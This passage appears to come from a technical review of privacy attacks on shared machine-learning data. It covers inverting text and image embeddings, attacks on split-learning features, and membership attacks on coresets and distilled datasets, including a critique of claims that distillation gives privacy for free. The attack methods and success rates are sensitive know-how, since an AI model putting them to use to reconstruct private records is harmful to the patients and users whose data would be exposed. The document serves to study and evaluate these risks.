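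The centres may also reveal more than the attack's results show. The purchases coreset had 10,000 centres, each covering about three customers on average. Each record is a list of yes-or-no answers, coded as ones and zeros. The centre of a cluster of two people shows which products both bought and which neither bought, and the centre of a cluster of one is that person's record. Lu and colleagues also tried sharing only centres, one for every two records, and the same attack was right 54.4% of the time on places and 51.9% on purchases. They did not look for centres containing only ones and zeros, which would be exact copies of real records.

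Both coresets also made the model less accurate. To match the accuracy of training on the full dataset, a coreset had to be about as large, which left no privacy. The 2025 membership tests on coresets belong with the later attacks on distilled datasets.

### Turning embeddings back into text

An embedding encodes one record without mixing in others, so any protection comes from the information that the network discards. Search engines and chatbots store embeddings of documents in databases, often run by another company. Hospitals share embeddings too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) cites public releases of chest X-ray embeddings, and in *Embedding-Based Federated Data Sharing via Differentially Private Conditional VAEs* (2025) each clinic first converts its images into embeddings with DINOv2, a widely used public network.

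If the encoder is public, an attacker can run it on public texts or images to make any number of pairs of originals and encodings. They can then train a second network, the decoder, to turn the encodings back into the originals. Attacks on features are older than today's encoders. Al-Rubaie and Chang (2018), in *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning*, describe how researchers rebuilt fingerprint images from the ridge details that scanners store, and touchscreen gestures from their speed and direction.

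*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) presents Vec2Text, a method that works well for recovering sentences from their embeddings. A decoder makes a first guess at the text. Vec2Text then repeatedly embeds the guess, compares the result with the target embedding, and uses a second network to correct the wording. The attacker can tell when a guess is right because its embedding matches the target.

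Most of the attack's accuracy came from the corrections. On Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, the first guess was never exactly right. After 20 corrections, 40% of the passages were exact, and with 50 corrections and several candidates at each step, 92% were. Longer texts were much harder to recover. On passages averaging about 80 tokens, embedded with a different encoder, at best 8% were exact. Morris and colleagues also tried the attack on 32-token extracts from clinical notes, with the patients' real names replaced by invented ones. It recovered 89% of full names and 26% of the extracts exactly. Some failures were close, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson".

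Newer commercial encoders are vulnerable too. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text on three encoders and tested it on prompts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five corrections. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Vec2Text recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization. For Mistral's encoder, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%. Training Vec2Text on the OpenAI encoder took about two and a half days on five GPUs. The health prompts were questions people might ask a chatbot, often with stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", so the figures do not carry over to medical records.

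Other attacks avoid training a decoder for each encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) introduced ZSinvert, which searches for text whose embedding matches the target. On emails from the energy company Enron, it leaked sensitive information at a rate above 80% for every encoder tested. It seems to recover the gist better than the wording. In later tests reported in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), its texts had embeddings close to the targets but shared few words with the originals.

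Keeping the encoder secret gives some protection. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), all the reconstruction attacks it reviews need either access to the encoder or some leaked texts with their embeddings. But Jha, Zhang and colleagues needed neither in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). Different encoders arrange texts in similar patterns, so the researchers could translate a database of embeddings from an unknown encoder into a known encoder's embedding space. They could then classify the hidden documents and infer sensitive attributes.

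### Adding noise to embeddings

Adding a small amount of random noise to embeddings seemed to protect the original text with little loss of search quality. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 made search results only 2% worse but cut Vec2Text's score for matching the original wording to 13% of its previous level. They presented this as a defence against naive attacks.

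Wang and colleagues built an attack that accounts for the noise. Vec2Text does poorly on noisy embeddings because it corrects its guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the target, and noise in both distorts the corrections. The new attack first passes both embeddings through a network that removes noise. The attacker has no clean embeddings to train this network on, but if they know how strong the noise is, they can use a statistical formula to estimate the network's error from noisy embeddings alone. They can measure the strength of the noise by submitting the same text several times.

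On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the new attack scored 0.49 on ordinary text with noisy embeddings. Vec2Text scored 0.19 when trained on noisy embeddings, and 0.63 when there was no noise. The new attack was not trained on medical exam questions and scored 0.49 on them, compared with 0.17 for Vec2Text. Doubling the noise lowered the new attack's score on ordinary text only to 0.40.

### Features of images in split learning

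In split learning, the data owner runs the first few layers of a network and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. During training, the server sends back the gradients the owner needs to adjust its layers. A phone or clinic can use a large model this way without uploading raw images, but the server still receives features of every image.

These features can closely resemble the image. *Differentially Private CutMix for Split Learning with Vision Transformer* (Oh, Baek and colleagues, 2022) points out that vision transformers lack the layers that merge neighbouring pixels in older networks. It proposes that each participant send only some patches of its features, with added noise, and that the server combine patches from several participants into one set. Without the noise, this method reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 57% for ordinary split learning.

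An attacker who knows the owner's layers can train a decoder or search for an image with matching features. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) improves the search with a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images by gradually removing noise. At each step, the method steers the image's features towards those the server received. In tests on 30 photographs with two popular encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP, it recovered high-quality images even from deep layers and despite two existing defences. The diffusion model can fill in plausible details that the features do not contain, so a realistic result may be wrong in places.

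The attacker does not always need to know the owner's layers. *LightSplit* (2026) describes one attack that needs only the network's design, and another that trains a substitute for the owner's layers on public data. The server can also send false training signals to make the features easier to reverse, but the owner can detect this. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists similar attacks on language models.

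Attempts to reconstruct the original data from features sometimes fail. In *Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding* (2026), reconstructions from features of CIFAR-10 images did not clearly show what was in the originals, and structural similarity stayed below 0.17. This is evidence that some features are hard to reverse, but it covers only the attack tested.

An attacker may not need to see the image to identify the patient. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, tested an attacker who had the released embeddings, the public encoder and other brain scans. For the riskiest encoder, the closest match to a scan belonged to the same patient up to 99% of the time in one dataset and more than 90% in another, although nobody had trained it to identify people. The embeddings also revealed the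 patient's recorded sex with 91% to 96% accuracy. As with NeuraCrypt, someone who had a patient's scan could find the matching record and read any diagnosis released with it.

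## Distilled datasets and the claim of privacy for free

A distilled dataset contains only synthetic records, unlike a coreset, which contains some people's actual records. The owner starts with a few images and adjusts their pixels until a network trained on them performs well on the real data. In *Dataset Distillation*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018) compressed 60,000 handwritten digits into ten synthetic images, one per digit, which did not have to look like real digits. After a few training steps on those ten images, a network with fixed starting weights was nearly as accurate as one trained on all the real digits.

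Dataset distillation was introduced in 2018 to make training sets smaller, not to protect privacy. In *Privacy for Free*, Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) argued that it also protects the people in the data as a by-product. Their paper won an award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Within months, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) disputed both its proof and its experiments in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*.

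### From real records to synthetic pixels

Suppose the owner wants to replace a real dataset T of n records with a synthetic dataset S of m records, where m is much smaller than n. Let L(θ; T) be the total error on T of a network with parameters θ. The original method is to

minimise L(θ_S; T) over S, where θ_S minimises L(θ; S).

This is a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation inside another. The inner one trains a network on the synthetic images, and the outer one changes their pixels so that the trained network makes fewer errors on the real data. Calculating how each pixel affects those errors requires working back through the whole training run, which is slow, so most later methods match something easier to compute. One exception, KIP, keeps the original goal but replaces the network with an approximation whose trained state has an exact formula.

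Gradient matching compares the gradients that the real and synthetic data produce on the same network. The owner tries to

minimise E[Σₜ D(∇L(θₜ; S), ∇L(θₜ; T))] over S,

where ∇L is the gradient, θₜ are the parameters at step t of training, D measures the distance between two gradients, and E averages over random starting networks. If the gradients match at every step, training on S follows the same path as training on T, as *Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) explains. According to *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization* (2022), this amounts to matching averages of local image features, with more weight on the features that most affect the error. A record that the network gets badly wrong also contributes more to the gradient than one it classifies with confidence, so unusual patients can have more influence than typical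 ones.

Gradient inversion attacks on federated learning use the same calculation, since the attacker also searches for images that produce a given gradient. But the owner matches a gradient that combines many records. If a class had only one record, gradient matching would be equivalent to running the attack on that record.

Distribution matching does not train a network at all. The owner passes both datasets through many networks with random weights and compares the average features, one class at a time. The goal is to

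minimise E‖(1/n) Σ ψ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ ψ(sⱼ)‖² over S,

where ψ is a random network, the x's are real records, the s's are synthetic ones, and E averages over the random networks. The synthetic set therefore carries class averages, like those in a digest, but for many feature extractors at once. Enough different averages can describe a dataset in great detail. If the owner allowed as many synthetic records as real ones, one perfect solution would be the real dataset itself.

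Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, proposed trajectory matching. The owner first trains networks on the real data and saves their parameters along the way. The owner then picks a saved point θ_a and a later one θ_b, trains a network from θ_a for N steps on the synthetic data, and adjusts S to

minimise ‖θ̂_N − θ_b‖² over S,

where θ̂_N are the parameters after those N steps. The synthetic set thus carries the combined effect of many steps of training on real records.

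Some of that effect is always lost. Nganjimi, Soltan and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Characterisation and Structured Trajectory Surrogates for Clinical Dataset Condensation*, prove that synthetic data can move a network only in directions that are combinations of the synthetic examples' gradients. They found the mismatch especially large for rare medical outcomes. But the method does not ensure that the lost part is the part that identifies people. *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (2023) found that larger synthetic sets do better when they match later stages of training. Networks tend to learn less typical examples at those stages, so larger sets may contain more information about unusual records.

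### The proof in *Privacy for Free*

In their proof about distribution matching, Dong and colleagues take one class at a time and analyze how much a single record x can affect a model trained on the synthetic data.

1. They assume that the feature extractor is linear, meaning that it only multiplies the pixels by random weights and adds the results. Matching the average features then means matching the average image, so S and T have exactly the same average.
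2. The owner starts from random noise that averages to zero. The optimisation adds the same image to every piece of noise, namely the average of the real data.
3. Removing x from the real data moves that average by at most 2B/n, where B is the largest possible size of a record. Every synthetic record moves by the same amount.
4. They assume that moving a record by a distance d changes the model's error on it by at most c × d, for some constant c. The total error on all m synthetic records then changes by at most 2cBm/n.
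5. They assume that training is random in a particular way: it produces parameters θ with probability proportional to exp(−L(θ; S)). A small change in the total error then causes only a small change in the probability of each model.

They conclude that the models with and without x differ by at most a constant times m/n, written O(m/n). They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. With 5,000 real images in a class and 50 synthetic ones, m/n is 1%. They don't estimate the constant, so the result gives no actual value of ε. They claim only that ε grows in proportion to m/n.

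In practice, people distil with nonlinear networks. Dong and colleagues point out that random networks roughly preserve distances between images, so matching features should still pull the synthetic data towards the real data. They also found that, in a simple network with one nonlinear step (ReLU), synthetic records move towards a weighted average of the real ones. In experiments, the averages of S and T moved closer together during distillation, though more slowly with the convolutional networks used for images.

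None of this extends the m/n bound, which requires every record to have a weight of 1/n. The pictures in the paper suggest that weights can be much larger. With ReLU, the synthetic horses seemed to be averages of groups of similar photographs, such as brown horses facing right on grass. In a group of 20, each photograph would have a weight of about 1/20 instead of 1/5,000.

### Starting from real images

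Instead of noise, the owner can start from copies of real images. In the linear case, each synthetic image is then a real image plus a shift, and the shift is the same for all of them:

sᵢ = xᵢ + (average of T) − (average of the starting images).

Suppose the records are ages with an average of 50, and the owner starts from two patients aged 30 and 60. Their average is 45, so the method adds 5 to each and releases 35 and 65. The 30-year gap is unchanged, so anyone who knows that the first patient is 30 can work out that the second is 60. The same applies to every pixel of an image. With more starting images, the shift shrinks because their average gets closer to the average of the whole class. Carlini and colleagues observe that the method then leaves the images essentially unchanged.

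Dong and colleagues recognised this risk. Their proof does not cover any record that the owner used as a starting image, and they tested the risk with a membership attack based on unusually small errors. They ran it on greyscale images of clothing (FashionMNIST), CIFAR-10 photographs and celebrity faces. The table gives the attacker's advantage over guessing, in per cent, for a synthetic set 1% of the size of the real one, with guessing scored as 0.

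| What the model trained on | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 1% of the real images | 21.0 | 92.8 | 84.0 |
| Distribution matching, started from real images | 83.7 | 64.2 | 47.0 |
| Gradient matching, started from real images | 81.6 | 56.6 | 28.0 |
| Distribution matching, started from noise | −0.3 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| Gradient matching, started from noise | 0.5 | 1.3 | −1.2 |

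Starting distillation from real images clearly leaks which images the owner chose. On the clothing images, it leaked far more than training directly on the chosen images. Dong and colleagues suggest starting only from images whose membership is hard to infer, but this would not help if the released images still resembled the originals.

When the owner started distillation from noise, the attack did no better than guessing. The stronger attack, which trains many models with and without each record, also failed, with an AUC below 0.51. These results are evidence that a model trained on distilled data reveals little about a typical image in a large class.

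But these tests attacked only the trained model. Dong and colleagues assume that the attacker also has the synthetic dataset, yet they tested that dataset only for visual similarity to real images. They looked for the real faces closest to each distilled face, using pixel differences and a measure designed to reflect human perception. The closest faces had similar outlines but different eyes and noses. This shows that the distilled faces were not near-copies, but a real record can affect a synthetic image without resembling it. Zhao and Zhang (2025) returned to this question in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, discussed in the next section.

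### What was wrong with the proof and the comparison

Carlini and colleagues object mainly to the proof's assumption about how training works. If training produced parameters with the assumed probabilities, a model trained directly on the raw data would already be differentially private, with ε equal to twice the range of the error on one record. A guarantee would not require distillation, and membership attacks on ordinary models would do badly if that range were small. In practice, such attacks often succeed. The assumption comes from earlier work on designing attacks, where a wrong assumption does not put anyone's privacy at risk.

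They also argue that the linear method is useless for distillation, because shifting every starting image by the same amount cannot make the images noticeably better for training. This is slightly overstated, since the images Dong and colleagues made from noise with the linear method trained a CIFAR-10 model to about 27% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. But distribution matching with nonlinear networks reaches about 60%, so the proof does not cover the information behind the additional accuracy.

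The comparison with real images was also unfair. The top three rows of the table come from a test on the images that the owner used and an equal number of unused ones. The bottom two come from a test on all members and non-members, which is much harder for the attacker. When Carlini and colleagues tested the random 1% of real CIFAR-10 images the same way as the bottom two, the attacker's advantage fell from 92.8% to 1.6%. Distribution matching scored 1.06%, with a margin of error of 1.2 points, so the difference is not statistically significant.

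A random 1% of the data does so well in this test because the other 99% of members have no effect on the model. Carlini and colleagues put the highest expected score for any attack at 2%. An owner could therefore publish hundreds of people's unaltered images and still pass.

### Comparison with differentially private training

Distillation also reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, distribution matching gave 59% accuracy, while the best models trained on the full dataset exceed 96%. Carlini and colleagues compared distillation with differentially private training, which limits each record's effect on every update and adds noise. They trained two models using the same kind of network as Dong and colleagues, and included published results from 2020 and 2022 in the comparison.

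| Method | Accuracy (%) | Guaranteed ε | Attacker's advantage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 59 | none | 1.1 ± 1.2 |
| Private training, same network | 61 | 8 | 2.8 ± 0.8 |
| Private training with very little noise, same network | 77 | over 5,000 | 3.0 ± 1.0 |
| Private training, 2020 method | 64 | 2 | below 0.8 |
| Private training, 2022 method | 66 | 2 | below 0.8 |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that distribution matching is never better on any measure. That is a little too strong for the two models they trained themselves, because the attack did slightly better against those than against distillation, although the margins of error overlap. The two published methods support the conclusion better because they are more accurate than distillation, show no sign of leaking more, and have a meaningful guarantee.

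However, private training produces one finished model, while a distilled dataset lets other people train their own, so a hospital that needs to share data might still prefer the dataset. Dong and colleagues therefore compared distillation with generators of differentially private synthetic data. On the clothing images, with a synthetic set 1% the size of the real one, distribution matching reached 85% accuracy and a generator with ε = 2 reached 55%.

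To put the two on the same scale, Dong and colleagues estimated an "empirical" ε of 2.30 for distribution matching. They calculated it as the logarithm of the ratio of the attack's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate, so 2.30 means that the attack was about ten times as likely to flag a member as a non-member. They acknowledged that this was not the real ε, but used it to rank the methods.

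An attack can only give a lower bound on ε, since a better attack might find more leakage. Carlini and colleagues add that a ratio from one point of one test may be a fluke and is not reliable even as a lower bound. In a paper at the security conference NDSS, Zheng and Li also call the link that Dong and colleagues drew to differential privacy "problematic". Zheng and Li propose distillation with added noise, which belongs with the provable methods described later.

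### Why a small average influence is not a guarantee

Like average accuracy, an empirical ε can be low even when an attack identifies some people with certainty. Carlini and colleagues give an example, which can be worked through with 1,000 members and 1,000 outsiders. Suppose 100 of each belong to a recognisable group, such as patients with a rare disease. An attack correctly identifies every member and every outsider in that group, and tosses a coin for everyone else. It labels 550 members and 450 outsiders as members, so the empirical ε is the logarithm of 550/450, or 0.2. The attack has exposed all 100 members in the group, even though an ε of 0.2 looks like excellent privacy.

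Carlini and colleagues also tested how much one record can matter in practice. They removed all but one image from one CIFAR-10 class, then made a second dataset that was identical except for one extra image in that class. They distilled both datasets many times with distribution matching, starting from noise, and trained models on the results. An attacker who saw only a model could tell whether the extra image had been in the data 100% of the time. In a class of two, the extra image had half of the influence on the average, compared with about 1/5,000 in a class of 5,000.

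The dataset was deliberately extreme, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary CIFAR-10 image is at risk. But differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so one such pair rules out a meaningful guarantee. A hospital's data may well contain a diagnosis with only one or two patients.

Even in a large class, a record with little influence on the released data can still be exposed. In Dong and colleagues' linear case, the released images have exactly the same average as the real ones, so an attacker who knows every record except one can recover the missing one by subtraction, as in the clinic example, whether n is 4 or 5,000. The starting noise gives no protection because it cancels out in the average. The m/n bound does not rule out this attack because it applies to a model trained on the synthetic data, not to the synthetic data themselves.

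### Condensed health records

In *Medical records condensation*, Wang, Thakur and colleagues (2023) applied distribution matching to patient records and claimed that hospitals could share the distilled data freely. For their best-known result, they distilled 5,120 stays from PhysioNet-2012, a public collection of intensive-care records, into 20 synthetic ones. They then trained 11 kinds of network on these to predict which patients would die in hospital. The average AUC was 0.803, compared with 0.858 for the full data, and the file shrank from 88 megabytes to 0.17. Using 80 synthetic stays raised the AUC only to 0.804.

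The AUC fell more on their other two datasets. For 14,698 stays from MIMIC-III, another intensive-care collection, it fell from 0.840 to 0.756 with 1,200 synthetic stays. For diagnosing Covid-19 from breathing sounds, it fell from 0.737 to 0.642 with 80 synthetic recordings.

Wang and colleagues wrote that distillation "irreversibly conceals" information about individuals, and that hospitals could share the distilled data without legal concerns. They reasoned that each synthetic record combines many real ones, and compared releasing the set to publishing means and standard deviations. But each synthetic record contains 48 hourly values for 47 variables, so even 20 records contain about 45,000 numbers. The method also averages patients who died separately from those who survived. Because only 728 of the 5,120 patients died, each of them has about six times as much weight in their group's average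 as each survivor has in theirs.

They also argued that nobody can trace the synthetic data back to the patients without the random networks used in the distillation, which the owner discards. Discarding them is unlikely to give much protection, because the synthetic data have to match the real data on average across all such networks. An attacker can therefore generate new networks and use them to compare a patient's record with the synthetic data.

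The rest of Wang and colleagues' evidence concerns how the synthetic records look and how far they are from the real ones. A synthetic patient's height, for example, fluctuates over the 48 hours. In MIMIC-III, most real records were 0.4 to 0.9 units from their nearest neighbour, while the synthetic ones were 1.3 to 1.4 units from the nearest real record. This makes copies in the set unlikely, but it does not rule out the subtraction attack, which works even when every synthetic record looks like noise. Wang and colleagues did not report a membership attack. Their study appeared eight months after Carlini and colleagues' reply to *Privacy for Free*, but it cites neither paper.

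The study appears to have remained a preprint, and no direct rebuttal seems to have appeared. Both its first version, *Is dataset condensation a silver bullet for healthcare data sharing?*, and the retitled version claimed "bona fide de-identification". Two of the researchers, Anshul Thakur and David Clifton, have since become more cautious. Their 2025 paper with Nganjimi, Soltan and colleagues, *Improving Clinical Dataset Condensation with Mode Connectivity-based Trajectory Surrogates*, still called condensed datasets "privacy-preserving". In March 2026, Thakur, Molaei and colleagues, in *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models*, described the protection as "inherent, albeit informal" and added calibrated noise to obtain a guarantee. A month later, Nganjimi and colleagues wrote that condensed datasets give no formal guarantee by themselves and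 that sharing them safely would require differential privacy.

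## Attacks on distilled datasets

*Privacy for Free* measured leakage mainly for typical images, and its critics responded by testing an extreme dataset in which one class had only one or two images. Zhao and Zhang measured leakage for the most exposed people in an ordinary dataset, which neither test had done. They covered distillation and three other ways of training a model on selected or synthetic images instead of the full private dataset.

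### Choosing the most exposed records

A network can classify most photographs of cats by learning what cats have in common, but it has to memorise an image that doesn't fit the pattern. Its error on that image then depends heavily on whether the image was in the training data. Finding the most exposed records in a real dataset would take a great many attacks, so Zhao and Zhang created highly exposed records by giving wrong labels, such as "dog" for a cat, to 500 randomly chosen images from the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. These planted records, known as canaries, stand in for people such as a patient whose diagnosis doesn't match the usual signs, although Zhao and Zhang note that even more exposed records may exist.

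For most methods, they trained 32 models. Each canary was in the private data used to produce 16 of them, and the other 49,500 images were in the data for all 32. They used the stronger membership attack, which compares models trained with and without a record, and counted the canaries it found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attacker saw only the finished model, not the synthetic images.

| What the model trained on | Accuracy (%) | Canaries found (%) | Time (ordinary training = 1) |
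|---|---|---|---|
| The full private dataset | 94.8 | 100 | 1 |
| A coreset of 20,000 real images | 92.6 | 72.9 | 2.9 |
| Data-free knowledge distillation | 92.1 | 43.4 | 2.9 |
| Images redrawn by a diffusion model | 82.6 | 12.7 | 385 |
| Trajectory matching, started from public images | 80.4 | 0.18 | 40 |
| The full dataset, differentially private training, 4 epochs | 83.3 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| The full dataset, differentially private training, 16 epochs | 90.4 | 9.3 | 1.9 |

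The coreset in the table consists of images that a network repeatedly learned and then forgot during training. Such images are more informative than randomly chosen ones, which gave an accuracy of 90.6%. But they are also more unusual, and the selection included 74% of the canaries, compared with about 40% for a random choice. The attack found nearly every canary in the coreset. Some ordinary images that had been safe in the full dataset also became easy to identify in the smaller set.

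In data-free knowledge distillation, the owner first trains a teacher network on the private data. A generator then makes synthetic images that produce the same internal statistics in the teacher as real ones, and a student network learns to copy the teacher's outputs on them. The student never trains on a private image, yet the attack found 43% of the canaries. In one example, a synthetic image looked nothing like a canary (structural similarity of 0.17), but the two produced almost identical outputs. By learning to match such outputs, the student also copies part of what the teacher memorised. The student gave the canaries their wrong labels only 5% of the time, compared with 100% for the teacher, so checking its answers alone would have missed the leak.

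For the diffusion method, Zhao and Zhang fine-tuned a public image generator on the private images and had it redraw each one, keeping the original label. The attack found 12.7% of the canaries. When the generator worked from text descriptions instead of private images, the attack did little better than guessing.

### Leakage from the starting images

Zhao and Zhang distilled CIFAR-10 into 10,000 synthetic images, 1,000 per class. When they started distribution matching from real images, the model reached 84% accuracy and the attack found 18% of the canaries. Starting from noise reduced the share of canaries found to 0.24%, but accuracy fell to 73%. The next table separates the canaries that served as starting images from the rest.

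| Distillation method, started from real images | All canaries found (%) | Starting images found (%) | Other canaries found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 18.0 | 88.9 | 0.16 |
| Gradient matching | 17.7 | 88.7 | 0.09 |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | 1.5 | 7.0 | 0.11 |
| Difficulty-aligned trajectory matching (DATM) | 1.3 | 36.1 | 0.24 |

Almost all the measured leakage came from the starting images, so the overall rates also depend on how many canaries happened to be among them. The first three rows are consistent with about 20% of canaries being starting images, as expected when 1,000 of the 5,000 images in each class are starting images. The DATM row is consistent only with a share of about 3%. DATM therefore looks as safe as MTT overall, but a canary that became a starting image was five times as likely to be found under DATM as under MTT.

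MTT's low rate is also misleading because the synthetic images made from private ones look almost the same as the originals, so anyone who receives the set can see the private photographs. The attack does not detect this because it examines only the trained model, which memorises the slightly altered copy with its wrong label but responds to the original much like any unfamiliar photograph. Starting MTT from public images removed the visible copies and brought the attack close to random guessing.

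Zhao and Zhang explain why canaries outside the starting set were safe. Only about 1% of the images were mislabelled, so the mislabelled images barely changed the class averages that distribution matching uses. The other methods copied the early or middle stages of training, before the network had memorised the canaries. Canaries may not be safe in a very small class or with a method that copies later stages.

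Zhao and Zhang conclude that differentially private training gives the best combination of accuracy, privacy and speed. It is much faster than distillation and more accurate than the safest distilled set. But the attack succeeded in 0.18% of member tests against trajectory matching from public images, compared with 0.40% against differentially private training. Each canary was a member for 16 models, which gives 8,000 member tests, so the attack succeeded about 14 and 32 times, compared with 8 for guessing. The difference is too small to settle which method is safer. The differentially private training also had no meaningful privacy guarantee, because its values of ε were about 44 million and 180 million. Zhao and Zhang used it as a practical defence that adds a little noise, and their comparison shows only that this defence did well against the same attack.

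### The Information Revelation Attack

In March 2026, Chen, Zhu and colleagues appeared to find far more leakage with an attack described in *Turning Black Box into White Box*. They assume that an owner posts a distilled dataset online and that the attacker has auxiliary data resembling the private records. They tested their three-stage Information Revelation Attack on five distillation methods that match training trajectories, including MTT and DATM.

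The attacker first works out which distillation method and network design the owner used to make the synthetic set. To do this, the attacker distils the auxiliary data with each combination of the five methods and four network designs, trains networks on the results, and records how the error falls with each epoch. Each of the 20 combinations tends to produce a differently shaped curve. A classifier trained on 8,000 of these curves identified the combination behind new ones about 80% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 5% for guessing. Chen and colleagues also prove that two sufficiently similar datasets produce similar curves. However, the attack needs different methods to produce different curves, and the evidence for that comes from the experiment, not the theorem.

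In the second stage, the attacker trains a local network on the synthetic set. This network should resemble one trained on the private data, because the synthetic set was designed to make a network train along the same path. The attacker passes known members and non-members through the local network, records the output of every layer, and uses these outputs to train a classifier to predict whether new records are members. In the third stage, the attacker uses the local network to guide a diffusion model towards images like those in the private dataset.

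| Private dataset | Members found at 0.1% false positives (%) | Generated images placed in the intended class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.2 to 77.6 | 77 to 95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 to 30.1 | 52 to 63 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.7 to 19.7 | 32 to 37 |

The first stage seems to have added little to the other two. Chen and colleagues used ResNet-18 for every local network, whichever of the four designs the owner had used. With 1,000 images per class from the SelMatch method, the attack found between 74% and 78% of members for each of the owner's designs.

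Chen and colleagues found that more useful synthetic sets leaked more. The lowest share of members found, 3.2%, came from an MTT set that trained a model to 55% accuracy, while the share was 75% for a SelMatch set that gave 83% accuracy. In one exception, increasing a DATM set from 100 to 1,000 images per class raised accuracy from 76% to 83% for one network design, but the share of members found fell slightly, from 76% to 73%. The methods also differ in how they build their sets, as well as in accuracy. SelMatch starts from selected real images and changes only some of them, so its sets reveal some members directly.

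### Did the attack detect members?

A membership test needs members that influenced the synthetic set and comparable non-members that did not. Chen and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training images at random, distilled 80% of them, and put the other 20% into the attacker's auxiliary data "as the member samples". If this description is accurate, the attacker's classifier learned from "members" that were left out of the distillation and so had no effect on the synthetic set. The description may be a mistake, and the attacker may have had real members to learn from, but that would contradict the stated assumption that the attacker has no access to the private dataset.

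Chen and colleagues used CINIC-10 as auxiliary data for CIFAR-10, but do not state where the non-members in the final test came from. If the non-members came from CINIC-10, the classifier could have scored well by recognising which dataset an image belonged to. CINIC-10 combines all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018, *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*). Darlow and colleagues warn that the two sources may differ in distribution, and describe CINIC-10's images as noisier and not always centred on the object.

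The overlap between the collections complicates this explanation. CINIC-10's training part has 90,000 images, of which 20,000 are CIFAR-10 training images. About 16,000 of these would have been in the 80% that Chen and colleagues distilled, so unless they removed the overlap, they labelled thousands of true members as non-members, which would normally make an attack look worse. A classifier that recognised only the source would flag the CIFAR-10 images among the non-members as often as it flagged members. Since these images make up 22% of the non-members, the classifier could find only about 0.5% of members before its false-positive rate passed 0.1%. Source recognition alone therefore cannot explain true-positive rates above 70% if the non-members used for testing were a random sample of CINIC-10's training part. It could explain them if Chen and colleagues used only the ImageNet photographs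 from CINIC-10.

Other results fit either explanation. When Chen and colleagues gave the classifier only the local network's final output, the share of CIFAR-10 members it found fell from 53.1% to 3.3%. They take this as evidence that access to the hidden layers exposes members. But hidden layers also carry information about texture and framing, which would help a classifier tell two collections apart. A more accurate local network may also have more informative layers, which could explain why better synthetic sets seemed to leak more.

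Zhao and Zhang's results are a reason to doubt the highest figures. With DATM and 1,000 distilled images per class, their attack found 0.24% of the canaries that were not starting images. Chen and colleagues report finding 71% to 78% of all members in the same setting. They distilled from 4,000 original images per class, so at most a quarter of the members could have been starting images, and most of those found must have been other images. Both results can be right only if hidden layers, which Zhao and Zhang did not use, reveal a great deal about ordinary images. This is possible but needs a direct test.

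A membership inference evaluation can be checked by running an attack that never consults the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that such an attack should do no better than guessing. In many published tests on large models it does do better, for instance because the members are older web pages than the non-members. Matching the two groups on average may not fix this, because their most unusual records may still differ, and those records matter most at a very low false-positive rate.

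*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) replaces the attacked model with a "blind" one trained on entirely different data, then repeats the test with the same records and labels. It counts only accuracy above the blind model's as evidence of leakage. For the Information Revelation Attack, the blind model would be a local network trained on a synthetic set distilled from unrelated photographs. If the attack still found 70% of the "members", it would be detecting where the images came from rather than whether they were in the training data.

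### A picture of the right class is not a recovered record

The third stage produces realistic images, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether these images match particular private records. They count a generated image as a success if a classifier trained on the private data puts it in the intended class. On CIFAR-10, for example, a generated image of a horse succeeds if the classifier labels it a horse, but a photograph of a horse that was never in the dataset would usually pass the same test.

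Their own definition of this attack also requires each generated image to lie within a set distance of a real training image. They measured distances using a network's features, and guidance from the local network cut the average from 1,048 to 489. But they set no threshold for a match and did not compare these distances with those of real photographs from outside the dataset. The smaller distance may mean only that the generated images became more typical of their class. The diffusion model was also trained on the auxiliary data, so even a close copy of a CIFAR-10 image could have come from that data.

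The same measure can mislead when each class is a person. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) collected generated faces that had failed an independent check for likeness to the intended person. Depending on the attack and classifier, between 74% and 98% of these faces still passed the usual test, compared with fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs of other people. The attack searches for an image that one classifier accepts, and other classifiers trained on the same people often accept it too, even without a visible likeness. Ho and colleagues found many such false successes across 27 versions of these attacks and recommend evaluating the images with a general-purpose model that can compare them.

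### Recent tests and defences

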